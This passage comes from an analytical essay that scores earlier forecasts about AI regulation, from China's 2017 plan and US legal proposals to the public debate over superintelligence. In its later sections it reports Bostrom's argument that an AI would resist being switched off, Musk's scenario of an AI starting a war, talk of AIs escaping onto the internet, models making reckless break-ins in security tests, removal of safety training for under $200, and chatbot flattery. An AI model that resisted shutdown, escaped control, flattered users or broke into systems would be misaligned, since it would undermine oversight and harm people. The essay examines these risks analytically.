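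A score of four targets out of four is remarkable compared with the other documents, but the wording of the targets made it easy to achieve. The 2020 target included the words "initially" and "in some areas", so one or two rules would have been enough to meet it. The phrase "more comprehensive" in the 2030 target requires only that China have more rules than in 2025. If "laws" is read more strictly to mean a general AI statute, the 2025 target was only partly met.

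The plan was roughly right about when rules would come, but less accurate about which industries they would cover and which agency would lead. It gave priority to safety laws for self-driving cars and service robots, yet China still had no national statute on driverless cars at the end of 2025. It also put an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology in charge of implementation, but the internet regulator led on most of the binding rules.

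### Does power make a forecaster more accurate?

An observer who predicts a law is guessing what other people will do. A government that announces a law is also stating an intention, and the announcement itself can set officials to work. The chance that a plan succeeds is a product of three others:

$$P(\text{done}) = P(\text{still wanted}) \times P(\text{still in power} \mid \text{still wanted}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{both})$$

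Suppose the first two chances are 90 per cent each and the third is 80 per cent. The plan then has about a 65 per cent chance of meeting all three conditions. An announcement is good evidence, but any of the conditions can fail.

The Obama White House carried out the plan that fell due before it left office, publishing its follow-up report on AI and jobs in December 2016. Most of its longer-term recommendations depended on people it had not chosen. The European Parliament kept its power and called for a liability law more than once, but it could not pass one without the Commission and the member states. China's State Council stayed in power, remained interested in AI, and could write rules without a coalition partner.

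The best comparison comes from the Federal Aviation Administration, because the White House report included both the agency's forecast of what drone owners would do and its plan for its own rules. The agency forecast that owners would have registered more than 600,000 drones for commercial use by August 2017. The number was about 110,000 at the end of that year, so the forecast was more than five times too high. The agency also planned rules to let small drones fly over people, and it issued them in December 2020, later than the report's readers would have expected. One pair of predictions proves little, but the difference is what one would expect if organisations are better at predicting what they control.

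Control also lets a planner change how its plan is judged. The 2017 Chinese plan provided for annual assessments and for "dynamic adjustment" of its programmes as technology developed. In August 2025 the State Council issued a further plan, "AI Plus", with new goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. According to SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, these include more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI applications such as agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that can choose among different estimates is also unlikely to report a failure. The 2017 plan set a target of more than 400 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2025. Chinese official and semi-official estimates for 2024 alone ranged from about 600 billion to 900 billion yuan, depending on the definition of the core industry, and all of them met the target.

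Power therefore explains only part of China's high score, and loose wording may explain as much. The Stanford panel had no power, yet its main forecast about US law also came true. It predicted that Congress would not take a particular step, and the no-change rule would have given the same forecast. The Chinese planners predicted that a country with almost no AI rules would have a body of them within eight years, and in 2017 the no-change rule would have given the opposite forecast. Observers can do well by predicting inaction, but predicting when it will end is much harder. On that question, a plan with target dates from a government able to carry it out was better evidence in 2017 than the opinion of an expert panel.

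## How legal scholars expected AI to be regulated

Legal scholars made few direct predictions about what governments would do. They looked at how people build AI and how it causes harm, then worked out which kinds of regulation could succeed. Most of their conclusions are proposals, but these rest on predictions about computers, courts and Congress that we can check. The verdicts in this section are our own.

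### Why AI looked hard to regulate

Scherer (2016), a practising attorney, made the most thorough argument. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* first covers why any part of government might struggle to deal with AI, and then which part is best suited to the task.

Regulators need to know what they are regulating, but experts had no agreed definition of AI, and the leading textbook offered eight. Some compare machines with people, but people tend to stop calling a task intelligent once a computer can do it, as happened with chess. Others define AI by its pursuit of goals, but that could cover a simple stamping machine. Scherer settled for defining AI as machines that do tasks that would require intelligence in a person, and admitted that this definition was circular.

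Scherer next described problems with ex post regulation, meaning liability or penalties that apply after harm. Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen, but designers often want AI to find solutions that nobody expected. His example was C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer samples and found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's outcome better than the cancer cells did. The behaviour of a system that keeps learning after its sale also depends on experiences its maker can't control. A court might decide that those experiences caused the harm, and leave the victim without compensation. Humans might also lose control of a system, and penalties after a catastrophe would come too late.

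Ex ante regulation, which applies before release, faced four difficulties of its own:

- Development can be *discreet*, because it needs little visible equipment.
- It can be *diffuse*, with contributors in many countries and no common employer.
- It can be *discrete*, because a system may combine parts that different people made years apart without coordinating.
- The result can be *opaque*, because outsiders may be unable to see how it works.

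Nuclear plants and car factories needed large sites and large companies, so regulators knew where to look. But someone could write AI code in "a garage, a dorm room, or the lobby of a train station". Scherer cited a free machine learning library that nine people in at least four countries changed nineteen times on one day in April 2015.

In a post for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher reconstructed the case as three arguments containing eight problems. His reconstruction shows that some of the problems are more serious than others.

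| Argument | Problem | Danaher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | No adequate definition of AI | Manageable |
| After release | Harm is hard to foresee | Probably not very serious |
| After release | The people responsible for a system lose control of it | A real problem |
| After release | Nobody can control the system | A real problem, and much more worrying |
| Before release | Discreet development | Serious |
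| Before release | Diffuse development | Among the most serious |
| Before release | Discrete components | Serious |
| Before release | Opaque systems | Among the most serious |

Danaher pointed out that the first argument works only if regulators need a precise definition. The law already regulates "energy" and "medicine", which are also vague terms. He suggested putting a broad definition in the statute and letting regulators decide what deserved attention. On foreseeability, he replied that the law can already hold people liable without proof of fault, and could extend those rules to AI.

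### Certification in return for lighter liability

Scherer also thought the difficulties could be overcome. He proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. A company seeking certification would hand over its complete source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Companies could still sell uncertified systems but would face much harsher liability for them.

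If a household robot certified by the agency injured a visitor, the visitor would have to prove that somebody had been negligent. If the robot was uncertified, the visitor could recover the full loss from any company in the supply chain, including the shop, without proving negligence. That company would then have to pursue the others for their shares. The agency would also run a fund for people who won a claim over a certified system when every company involved was insolvent.

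The value of a certificate to a company is roughly

$$\text{saving} = p \times \min(H, A) \times (1-n)$$

where *p* is the chance of an accident, *H* the damage, *A* the most the company could pay and *n* the chance that victims could prove negligence. Take an invented company with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage, which it could afford. If victims could prove negligence 30 per cent of the time, certification would save it $700,000 on average.

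The incentive to get a certificate is weaker when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the certificate saves the company only $70,000, because it can't lose more than it has. Scherer conceded that a stricter system, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for drugs, might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

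### Stronger and weaker alternatives

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, wanted that stricter system. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), he proposed a federal agency that could keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers proved them safe. He argued that lawsuits would be too slow and that one agency could hire better experts than fifty states or ten existing regulators. He also expected the same algorithm to be used in both cars and planes, so he thought dividing the work by industry would produce contradictory rules.

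Tutt gave sample standards. A self-driving car would need to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If fatal accidents happen at random, even a fleet with a perfect record would have to drive

$$\frac{\ln 20}{1.13} \times 100 \text{ million} \approx 265 \text{ million miles}$$

to prove it. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in 2020 and had reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. A company could therefore meet the standard only with cars already on the road. Tutt did allow for conditional approval, such as permission to drive only on highways, which would have reduced the problem. Scherer had worried that public use might be the only way to learn which systems were harmful.

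Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a milder approach in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), with a commission that would supply engineering expertise to other agencies. The paper opened with Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated unexpectedly. Some experts suspected the software, and the government had to ask NASA's engineers for help. Keay (2014), in *The case for a federal robotics commission*, called Calo's conclusion tentative. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* noted that he had ruled out an enforcement body like the FDA, but doubted from past experience that such a commission would turn out as he intended.

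Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, who study the governance of new technologies, proposed "governance coordinating committees". These would monitor a technology, bring together governments, companies and other groups, and suggest solutions without becoming another regulator.

Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, supported that idea and opposed new agencies. Writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, they argued that governments should permit experiments by default and deal with problems as they arose, through existing law and voluntary codes. They credited this approach with the success of the American internet industry. They also cited an estimate that if regulation slowed the arrival of driverless cars by 5 per cent, an extra 15,500 people would die over 31 years. The estimate shows that caution can lead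 to deaths, but it assumes that regulation is the cause of the delay. In practice, the technology itself took much longer than its supporters expected.

### Six claims against the record

| Claim | Main source | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be hard to define in law | Scherer | Came true |
| Unforeseeable behaviour will trouble the courts | Scherer | Partly came true |
| The US needs a specialist agency | Scherer, Tutt, Calo | Proposal, not adopted |
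| Some AI needs approval before sale | Tutt | Proposal, adopted in some fields and countries |
| Liability should be the main tool | Scherer | Proposal, not adopted in his form |
| Soft law is the likeliest route | Thierer and colleagues | Partly came true |

The EU's AI Act defines AI broadly, as Danaher had recommended, and the European Commission then had to publish guidelines in February 2025 on what the definition covers. Tutt proposed a more precise scale, which soon went wrong. He sorted algorithms into five types and used the label "sentient" for those able to pass a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed one in 2025, and very few people would say that this made it sentient. Scherer was right that AI is hard to define and that lawmakers could regulate it anyway.

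Scherer thought it "all but certain" that unforeseeable behaviour by AI would cause legal problems more often. It has, but courts generally haven't dismissed victims' claims because of it. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Scherer also foresaw that courts would have to decide whether AI is a product or a service, since strict liability normally applies to products. That question arose in a Florida case against Character.AI over the suicide of a teenager who had used its chatbot. The judge let product claims go ahead in May 2025, and the company settled in January 2026. So far Danaher's confidence in existing law looks justified, though the Character.AI settlement sets no precedent.

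*A specialist agency.* The United States has no AI regulator. The closest body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models by agreement with developers and gives technical advice, which is closer to Calo's proposal than to Tutt's. In 2023, Spain created a national agency to supervise AI. Scherer warned that an agency would struggle to hire the few people who understood a new technology, because companies would outbid it. By 2025, technology companies were reportedly offering some researchers more than $100 million.

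American courts have also become less friendly to powerful agencies. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reads the Court's recent decisions as an effort to shrink agencies to a size that judges and Congress can understand. Scherer's proposal gave Congress the final say on the definition of AI, which would have protected his agency on that point. Tutt wanted his agency to have a broad mandate, which would now be easier to challenge. His model was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which he called "remarkably nimble, powerful, scalable, and effective", but in February 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop nearly all work.

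*Approval before sale.* China, which requires approval for public chatbots, has come closest to what Tutt proposed. In the United States, the FDA had used its existing powers to authorise more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI by mid-2025. Interest in wider approval revived after ChatGPT, and so did the objections. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and that companies could capture the regulator. R Street's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* opposed the idea from a free-market position.

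*Liability.* No government has adopted Scherer's proposal to offer lighter liability in exchange for certification. A similar California bill in 2025 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, but it did not pass that year. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, is more loosely related to the proposal. It gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing. The largest payment by an AI company came from a kind of claim that Scherer's plan did not address. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

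*Soft law.* Thierer and colleagues called voluntary codes and similar measures "perhaps the likeliest way forward for much AI oversight". This describes American policy up to 2023 well, but it predicted little change, since US agencies were already using such codes for online advertising and facial recognition. Voluntary rules also became a model for binding ones. Companies began publishing safety frameworks by choice, and California then required large developers to do so. Europe and China adopted binding rules without waiting to see how well soft law worked.

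The same authors made a worse prediction about technology, expecting most AI to stay "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades. Their example was trading software that couldn't recommend a Chinese restaurant. Within six years a single chatbot could discuss both trading and restaurants, though most AI systems, counted individually, are arguably still specialised. The forecast mattered because the authors wanted separate rules for each application, which is hard to arrange when one model has thousands of uses.

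### Diffuse development and large data centres

Scherer wrote that anyone might be able to build advanced AI in secret, but a few pages later he argued that this was unlikely. Google had made more than a dozen AI and robotics acquisitions in 2013 and 2014, and other large companies had big projects of their own. If computing power turned out to be crucial, he wrote, governments and large corporations "may be the only entities capable of building strong AI systems". Thierer and colleagues cited his four difficulties as evidence that ex ante regulation might not work at all, but didn't mention that he thought secret development was unlikely.

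Computing power did turn out to be crucial. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 38 followed by 24 zeros.

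Scherer quoted the speeds of a typical laptop and of the fastest supercomputer of his day. The table compares them with 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the most that Meta used at once for that model. The comparison assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their top speed and does not adjust for the less precise arithmetic that AI chips do.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
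|---|---|---|
| Typical laptop, 2012 | 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 6.3 million years |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2015 | 3.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 9.4 years |
| 16,000 H100 chips | 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 18 days |

At about $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $400 million, and they would need roughly 20 megawatts of electricity. An installation that size is too large to hide in a dorm room, and the research group Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres with satellite images and building permits. For frontier models, the fear of discreet and diffuse development has not come true, but Scherer's conditional forecast about large organisations has.

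People have trained models across several countries, but on a much smaller scale. In 2024 Prime Intellect coordinated computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about 630 times fewer than Llama 3.1.

Diffuseness is a much bigger problem after training. Anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Changing such a model costs far less than making it. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Scherer's description of strangers modifying one another's components fits this stage well, and a regulator who inspects only the original developer will miss these modifications.

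Scherer also expected many companies to move their AI work abroad if rules at home became too intrusive. No leading American developer has moved its research abroad to escape the 2023 federal order or California's law, though neither may have been intrusive enough to test the prediction. Companies have found it easier to withhold products than to move. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable.

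### Regulating by the amount of computation

Because so few organisations could afford the largest training runs, regulators could use the size of a run to decide whom to regulate. The US executive order of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and California's frontier law uses the same figure. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts. These thresholds also spare small companies and avoid much of the argument over what counts as intelligence.

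Scherer had suggested something similar in 2016. The agency he proposed might have barred companies from testing uncertified AI on "systems above a certain threshold of computational power". His limit applied to the computer because he wanted to keep experiments contained. The later thresholds instead count all the operations used to train a model, as a rough sign of how capable it may be.

Training compute is becoming a rougher sign of a model's capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said that public estimates of the company's training runs had usually been too high.

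On those figures, most of the year's Claude models fall below California's threshold for a frontier model, though many may exceed the EU's lower one. The EU's rule is also more flexible. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is safe enough to be excused. This flexibility matters for models like DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from December 2024. Its training used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the EU threshold.

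Any fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln *g* years. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>25</sup> in about 25 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, or in about 15 months if they improve sixfold. Lawmakers can lower the threshold to keep up, but each cut covers more developers, including some whose models are harmless.

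Training a frontier model still takes a lot of computing power. A run just below 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take those 16,000 chips almost six months. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company needs it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms as well as for the final run. The figures weaken the case for using one training run to decide which models to regulate, but they have much less effect on the case for watching the few companies that own the largest data centres.

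### Where reasoning from the technology failed

The scholars' predictions were most accurate about features of AI that didn't depend on its price, and opacity is the clearest example. Scherer worried mainly that companies would keep their code secret and that defects in complicated systems would be hard to find. Ten years later, even developers with full access cannot fully explain how their largest models reach an answer.

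Concentration depended on cost, so predicting it required measuring how quickly cost was rising. In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than elevenfold a year. Much of that growth had happened by 2016, but legal scholars did not use such a trend in their debate. Scherer said only that computing power might prove crucial. In a 2017 primer on AI policy, Calo identified a different source of concentration, the enormous collections of data held by a handful of companies.

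Most of the proposals also assumed that an AI system would have a particular purpose. Scherer's proposed agency could certify a system for cars and then consider it for planes, and Tutt's sample standards covered driving, share trading and hiring. Tutt came closest to anticipating general-purpose models when he argued that one algorithm might work in many fields. He concluded that a single agency was necessary, and chatbots later did not fit clearly within any existing agency's remit.

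Tutt correctly predicted that leaving regulation to the states would produce a "checkerboard" of different rules. He was also right that it was safe to assume Congress would not regulate algorithms in detail. Yet his own proposal required Congress to pass a law creating the agency and giving it power over some of the country's richest companies.

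## Public warnings and their critics: which risks were foreseen

While lawyers debated agencies and liability, scientists and technology leaders argued publicly about which dangers of AI would matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman feared that people would lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Their fear implied overseeing research before such machines existed. Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Rodney Brooks, who had all spent years building AI systems, thought the fear was premature and preferred to regulate products such as self-driving cars. Other researchers worried about the harm algorithms were already doing in courts, police forces and welfare offices, and wanted immediate outside checks on those systems.

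Brooks marks some of his own predictions every year. The other verdicts below are new judgements.

### Bostrom's argument for starting early

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concerned machines that far exceed people in nearly every field, and it rested on two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that a machine with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Even a machine whose only goal was to count blades of grass would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, found the combined argument persuasive. He quoted a colleague of Bostrom's who said an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin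 drips".

Bostrom also thought a machine might improve very quickly once it could help with AI research. He treated the rate of improvement as effort ("optimization power") divided by difficulty ("recalcitrance"). If *I* is the machine's intelligence, *E* the effort of its human developers, *cI* the effort the machine adds and *R* the recalcitrance, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{E+cI}{R}$$

The machine passes what Bostrom called the crossover point when *cI* exceeds *E*. How fast its intelligence grows after that depends on *R*. For example, a hypothetical machine might start at 1 on some intelligence scale, do all the research itself and at first improve by 1 a year. If *R* stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 148 after five years. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, it reaches only 6 in that time.

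Brundage collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could outpace the rest of the world, because innovation happens in many places at once. Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, found little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio suspected that complexity makes intelligence much harder to improve beyond some point, which would make *R* rise steeply. Hanson's objection has held up best so far, since several companies have stayed within months of one another. Bengio later became one of the most prominent people warning about loss of control.

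Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made few forecasts about oversight. Bostrom wanted society to develop dangerous technologies more slowly and protective ones faster, but Brundage noted that Bostrom said little about which technologies he meant or how to do this. Bostrom also urged AI projects to collaborate.

### Musk and Altman ask for regulation

In August 2014 Musk tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Two months later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". According to CBS News' *Elon Musk says artificial intelligence is like "summoning the demon"*, he also suggested some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level".

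Elon Musk gave his fullest argument to a meeting of US governors on 15 July 2017. In the transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said regulation usually comes about in stages: bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years the government sets up an agency. He thought AI was a rare case in which waiting would be too late. He said companies would not slow down by themselves because a competitor with better AI would "crush" them. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'* (Morris, 2017) also reported a scenario in which an AI used hacking and false news to start a war and raise the value of defence investments. Three weeks later, Musk was more moderate and said governments should begin by studying AI, according to *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec,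 2017).

In early 2015, Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He set out his proposals in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates to the first week of March. He wanted a new US agency to which companies would periodically show what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from the internet and submit code to outside review. He "especially" thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for reading drafts. Altman and Musk were among the founders of OpenAI that December.

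Altman expected a well-funded group, probably with US companies involved, to build the first superhuman system. This looks right so far. He also expected governments to have more resources than any private company once they took the subject seriously. In 2026 the US government was still testing models built by others, usually by agreement with the developers, though it may not yet have taken the subject seriously in the sense Altman meant.

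### The case against alarm

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the most famous comparison in a 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Lynch (2017) later reported Ng's view that sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years, if it came at all. Ng thought talk of evil machines was hiding a more serious problem, the loss of jobs.

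Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "in the next few hundred years". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, thirty years of work would produce AI with the intentions of a lizard. His reasons were technical. A program could label pictures of cats without knowing what a cat was, and nobody could yet simulate the brain of a simple worm. A malevolent machine would need intentions, dexterous hands and a deep understanding of people.

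The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that such critics were answering a position Bostrom did not hold. His argument required a machine with a badly chosen goal, which need not hate anyone. Brooks also said that the people giving these warnings "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. That was true of Musk and Bostrom but not of Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's leading textbook.

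In March 2016 Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main US association for AI researchers when "we" would achieve superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who responded said within ten years, 7.5 per cent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni took this as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not assume a coming breakthrough.

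Etzioni did favour some regulation. The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a reprint of his *New York Times* article, contains three rules:

1. An AI system must obey the laws that apply to its human operator, and "My A.I. did it" must be no excuse.
2. It must disclose that it is not human.
3. It must not keep or reveal confidential information without permission from the source.

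Etzioni wanted every AI system to have an "off switch", but he opposed slowing down research because he thought China would then overtake the United States. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, had already warned against regulating too broadly.

### Harm from systems already in use

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated about 45 per cent of black people as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white people. The software's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that an imperfect score cannot be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at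 different rates. A regulator would therefore have to choose a definition of fairness rather than rely on better engineering.

A month later, Kate Crawford, who went on to co-found the AI Now Institute, wrote in the *New York Times* that anxiety about superintelligence was distracting people from discrimination that was already happening. In 2017, AI Now recommended that public agencies stop using "black box" systems for important decisions in areas such as criminal justice and welfare.

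Events soon supported these concerns. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter, and a year later the Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal. But these researchers had a much easier forecasting task than Bostrom, because they were predicting that a problem they had already documented would continue.

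### How soon loss of control would matter

Musk gave the only short deadline, in a comment on the website Edge in November 2014. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reports that he had meant to send it privately and that his staff confirmed it was authentic. The comment was public long enough to count as a public warning, though he might have worded it more carefully for publication.

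| Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014: a risk of something "seriously dangerous" within five years, ten at most | November 2024 | Did not come true |
| Etzioni's respondents, 2016: no superintelligence within ten years | March 2026 | Came true |
| Altman, 2015: superhuman machine intelligence is probably decades away | At least 2035 | Not yet due |
| Brooks, 2014: no malevolent AI for a few hundred years | 2200s or later | Not yet due |
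| Brooks, 2014: at best a lizard's intentions within 30 years | November 2044 | Too vague to score |
| Ng, 2017: sentient AI might take hundreds or thousands of years | None | Too vague to score |
| Musk, 2017: transport will be among the first things to become fully autonomous | None | Did not come true |

Musk used "seriously dangerous" to mean something much worse than a fatal car crash. The longer text in *Musk on AGI Timeframes* shows that he was writing about digital superintelligences escaping into the internet. Nothing like that had happened by his deadline of November 2024. But he predicted a risk rather than an event, and a risk can be real without causing harm. Less than two years after the deadline, Anthropic (September 2026) described its models' reckless break-ins during security tests. A twelve-year forecast would have looked much better, although these models were not superintelligent.

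The critics' longest-range claims have not yet been disproved, because they concern sentience and malice. Their practical advice has held up less well. Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI an "immense waste of time", but within ten years governments were paying staff to test whether models might evade human control. The best argument for his side is that the people who were worried in 2014 were studying machines that did not exist. If little of their early work applied to chatbots, starting early may not have helped much.

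Brooks (2017) was more specific, observing in September that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student a month into a first programming course. Within six years chatbots could do so easily. He also wrote that any machine clever enough to subvert society for a goal people had given it would have to understand the harm it was causing. That may be true, but a machine could understand the harm and continue anyway. Brooks dismissed hopes of proving mathematically that an AI shares human goals, writing that people had worked with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them. This view has held up better, as nobody has produced such a proof for a frontier model.

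### Whether governments would wait and companies would resist

Musk's claim that regulation follows harm was right about ordinary harms but not catastrophic ones. Five years after the first death in an automated-driving crash, the US car safety agency ordered companies to report such crashes. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act more than seven years after AI-generated fake pornography came to public attention. But President Biden's 2023 executive order, the EU's duties for the most powerful models and California's frontier AI law all came before any AI catastrophe.

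In Musk's defense, these measures are arguably weak, and Biden's order did not last. He could also claim some credit for the measures, since warnings like his helped put the subject on politicians' agendas, and his forecast of delay may have been less accurate because people listened to him.

He correctly predicted that companies would resist oversight, and his description of a race also proved accurate. OpenAI opposed California's first frontier bill in August 2024. A year later, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

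The industry was never united, however. Anthropic supported California's second bill, and Musk had backed the first. But in December 2025 his company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Such an agreement would still fall short of the agency Altman wanted in 2015.

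In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. The argument is convenient for a company trying to build superintelligence, but the steady fall in costs they cited is real.

### Whether distant risks crowded out present ones

Crawford and Ng both feared that talk of superintelligence would distract from existing problems. Researchers made the same complaint after ChatGPT's release in a May 2023 *Washington Post* report, which Slashdot's *Is Concern About Deadly AI Overblown?* summarises. They said that fear of killer AI drew attention away from copyright, privacy and surveillance.

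The prediction appears not to have come true. The best direct test came in 2025, when Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which still concerned them more. Similarly, European lawmakers added duties for powerful models without removing those on hiring, credit and policing.

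There are two good replies. First, an experiment on public opinion cannot show how ministers and funders would otherwise have spent their time, and the 2023 Bletchley summit did concentrate on frontier models. Second, the EU's 2026 postponement applied to the older duties, not those for powerful models. Fear of superintelligence probably did not cause the delay, but people still had to wait longer for protection from the harms Crawford had described.

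### *Superintelligence* after ten years

Two later assessments of Bostrom's book reached very different conclusions. In *Book Review*, a favourable post from 2026, Eden called many of its predictions "spot on". One was that rising demand from AI would push up the price of computer hardware, as it has for memory chips. Another was that a machine that only answered questions could still subtly manipulate people with plausible messages. Eden connected this with chatbots' tendency to flatter, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to one of its models in April 2025.

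Bostrom extended the recent rate of improvement in programs that play the board game Go and estimated that they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017, so simple trend extrapolation put the date several years too late.

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On*, a hostile essay from July 2024, credited Bostrom's book with making AI safety a serious subject but rejected most of its reasoning. The essay objected that software has no desires and that nobody knows how to make a machine feel anything. It called ChatGPT a "zombie librarian", useful but no existential risk. Yet it also conceded that Bostrom's machine would not need feelings to be dangerous. AlphaGo, for example, won without any desire to win. The essay's stronger argument is that many things would have to go wrong, one after another, for the catastrophe to happen,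 and ten years of events have not settled whether they would.

Both reviewers pointed to language. Bostrom wrote that anyone who built an AI that understood natural language as well as an adult would also have built one that could do everything else human intelligence can, or would be "a very short step" from doing so. Eden counted this as a miss because chatbots had not led to general intelligence or faster science. Eden wrote this before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which weaken the point about science. Bostrom's claim is too vague to score because he did not define "a very short step."

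### What the warnings missed

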